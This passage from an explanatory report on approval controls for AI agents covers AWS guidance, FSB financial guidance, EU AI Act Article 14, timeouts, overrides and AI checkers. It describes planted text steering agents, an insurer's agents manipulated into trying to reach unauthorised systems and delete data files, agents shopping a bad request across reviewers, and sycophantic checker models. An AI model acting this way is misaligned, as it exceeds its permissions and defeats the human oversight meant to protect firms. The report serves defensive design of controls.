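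| Transfers | Approved payee, within a limit on the total | New payee or unusual amount | A sum the company could not easily absorb | Large blockchain balance |
| Keys | Disabling one or two | Re-enabling one after a false alarm | Destroying one | No help, because deleting a key does not involve using it |

### What AWS and the Financial Stability Board ask for

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sorts agents' actions into three tiers. Reading data needs no approval, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. Fixed rules must decide the tier, because planted text could cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. The rules can also factor in the time of day, the request's source and how often similar requests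 have arrived.

The middle tier seems too strict, because requiring a reviewer for every low-risk change would come close to reviewing every action, which AWS itself warns leads to rubber-stamping. AWS's remedy is to let a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, such as restarting one named service, so that later matching requests can run without review. These standing approvals must be revocable, and AWS says they should not cover a whole type of action without limits on its details.

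AWS also wants reviewers to see the proposed action, the data behind it, its possible consequences and the agent's reasoning. The reasoning could help them understand an accidental error, but planted text can shape it too. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the FSB, would treat such reasoning as "unverified self-report", useful for investigation but insufficient as proof.

The FSB published draft guidance for financial firms in June 2026. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the guidance asked firms to consider audit trails, restrictions on direct access to payment systems, and human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above certain thresholds. Firms would choose these thresholds. Under the decision rule, the threshold should be much lower for irregular payments than for payments to familiar accounts.

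The final guidance, published on 15 October, says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final report in which a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

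JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* proposes choosing the control for each action according to its consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact. Some actions would be forbidden, and others would need one or two approvals. The bank opposes uniform controls because agents differ in what they can do and access.

MSP Advisory objects that a menu of voluntary practices, adjusted to each firm's size and risk, lets a firm justify adopting almost none of them. It wants four requirements for every high-stakes use: limits written in advance, independent checks, a named executive who accepts the remaining risk, and records that an outsider can examine. Writing limits in advance seems particularly reasonable for agents that move money, because a firm cannot enforce an agent's limits in software if it cannot write them down.

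Design Pty identifies a more practical gap in the draft, which called for human approval but did not explain how a firm should create, record and later verify it. A firm might think an emailed "OK" was enough, but the email would not show which account number the manager had seen. Binding the approval to the exact action, as Schrock's draft specifications do, would fill the gap.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

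Article 14 is legally binding, but it will rarely apply to the four actions. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and safety functions in critical infrastructure. An agent that pays invoices or renews certificates would not normally count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action.

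The article's two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them may be the system's operator. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the likely users.

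Requiring approvers to decide separately is worth copying in other approval systems, because a second approver who can already see the first one's approval has a reason to read less carefully.

These duties do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed the date for the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products.

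### When nobody answers

An approval request needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if no one answers in time. AWS recommends notifying a second reviewer or a manager, then falling back on a safe outcome, typically blocking the action. Blocking is usually safe for the four actions because the old software keeps running, the payment stays in the queue and the disabled key stays disabled. The main exception is certificate renewal, which should not depend on a person's answer.

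A larger pool of approvers also reduces delays. If each person has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, two named approvers will both answer in that time 81% of the time, while at least two people in a pool of four will do so 99.6% of the time. But neither the agent nor its user should choose which two, because they could pick the least careful.

Later reviewers should also see any earlier refusal of the same request. If each reviewer independently misses 10% of bad requests, an agent that submits a bad request to five reviewers has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval.

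### Emergency overrides

An override can mean stopping an agent or acting without the usual approvals, and these need opposite rules. JPMorgan Chase recommends that firms be able to halt an agent, restrict it or revoke its access. One person should be able to do this immediately. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation loses this unilateral control when its agents deal with agents that others run. The organisation's own services must therefore also be able to stop accepting outside requests.

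An emergency override that skips approval is justified when waiting would do more harm than the approval is likely to prevent. Suppose an outage costs $50,000 an hour, approval would take two hours, and the proposed repair has a one in 50 chance of causing another $1 million in damage. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad repairs would save $18,000 on average, but the wait would cost $100,000, so the engineer should make the repair without waiting for approval.

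The same reasoning is also a case against allowing an override for an urgent transfer to a new account. Fraudsters invent emergencies, so urgency raises *p*. If one such request in 20 is fraudulent, requiring approval for a $20 million transfer saves $900,000 on average, and few late payments cost that much. Key destruction never needs an override, because disabling the key is enough in an emergency.

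An agent should not be able to declare an emergency, since planted text could make it do so. A person should declare it using their own credential. The emergency override should cover only a short list of actions, expire after a set time, and alert colleagues immediately. Someone else should review each use the next day. Frequent overrides usually mean that the ordinary process is too slow or that people have found a way around it.

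### Can another AI system approve?

One argument for AI approvers is the volume of decisions that agents make. According to TechInformed, the Financial Stability Board's draft said that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and that people cannot practically monitor the growing number of agents' decisions in real time. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the draft as a response to the limits of human review. AI checks can also be more accurate. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a test, while its testers approved most of them.

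Checks by a model are also cheap enough for actions that do not justify a person's time. A check that costs five cents and catches half of the bad requests saves an average of 25 cents on the $5,000 release, so it is worth its cost, unlike a $150 human approval.

The main objection is that the checker may share the agent's weaknesses. MSP Advisory argues that a validation team can be separate from the developers and still fail in the same way if it uses a judge built on the same model. It adds that language models can yield to pressure, citing Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that leading assistants sometimes preferred answers that matched a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Shankar S, another respondent to the FSB's draft, criticised it for not requiring oversight to be independent of the system it oversees. In one of the draft's examples, a person steps in when the AI's output has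 low confidence, which would miss an agent that is confidently wrong.

MSP Advisory would require the checker to use a different family of models and, where possible, a different supplier and different training data. It would also track how often the checker disagrees with the system it checks, and treat too little disagreement as a failure. Its example of a bank doing this is a composite, so the example does not show how well the method works. Models from different suppliers may still make some of the same mistakes, because suppliers train them on much of the same public text.

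Disagreement is hard to interpret when bad requests are rare. If one payment in 10,000 is bad and there are 600 payments a month, a perfect checker would refuse one about every 17 months, so it might look as if it had stopped working. Planted test requests would give a much better measure, as they do for human approvers.

An AI checker should be able to refuse a request or send it to a person, but its approval should not count towards the number of people an action requires. An extra refusal causes some delay, but counting a misled model's approval could release the money. MSP Advisory also wants a named executive to accept the remaining risk, which a model cannot do. When the stakes are too low to justify human approval, a company can let software carry out a request that passes both its fixed rules and the AI check. If a payment requires two people's approval and the AI checker objects,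 both people should see the objection before they decide.
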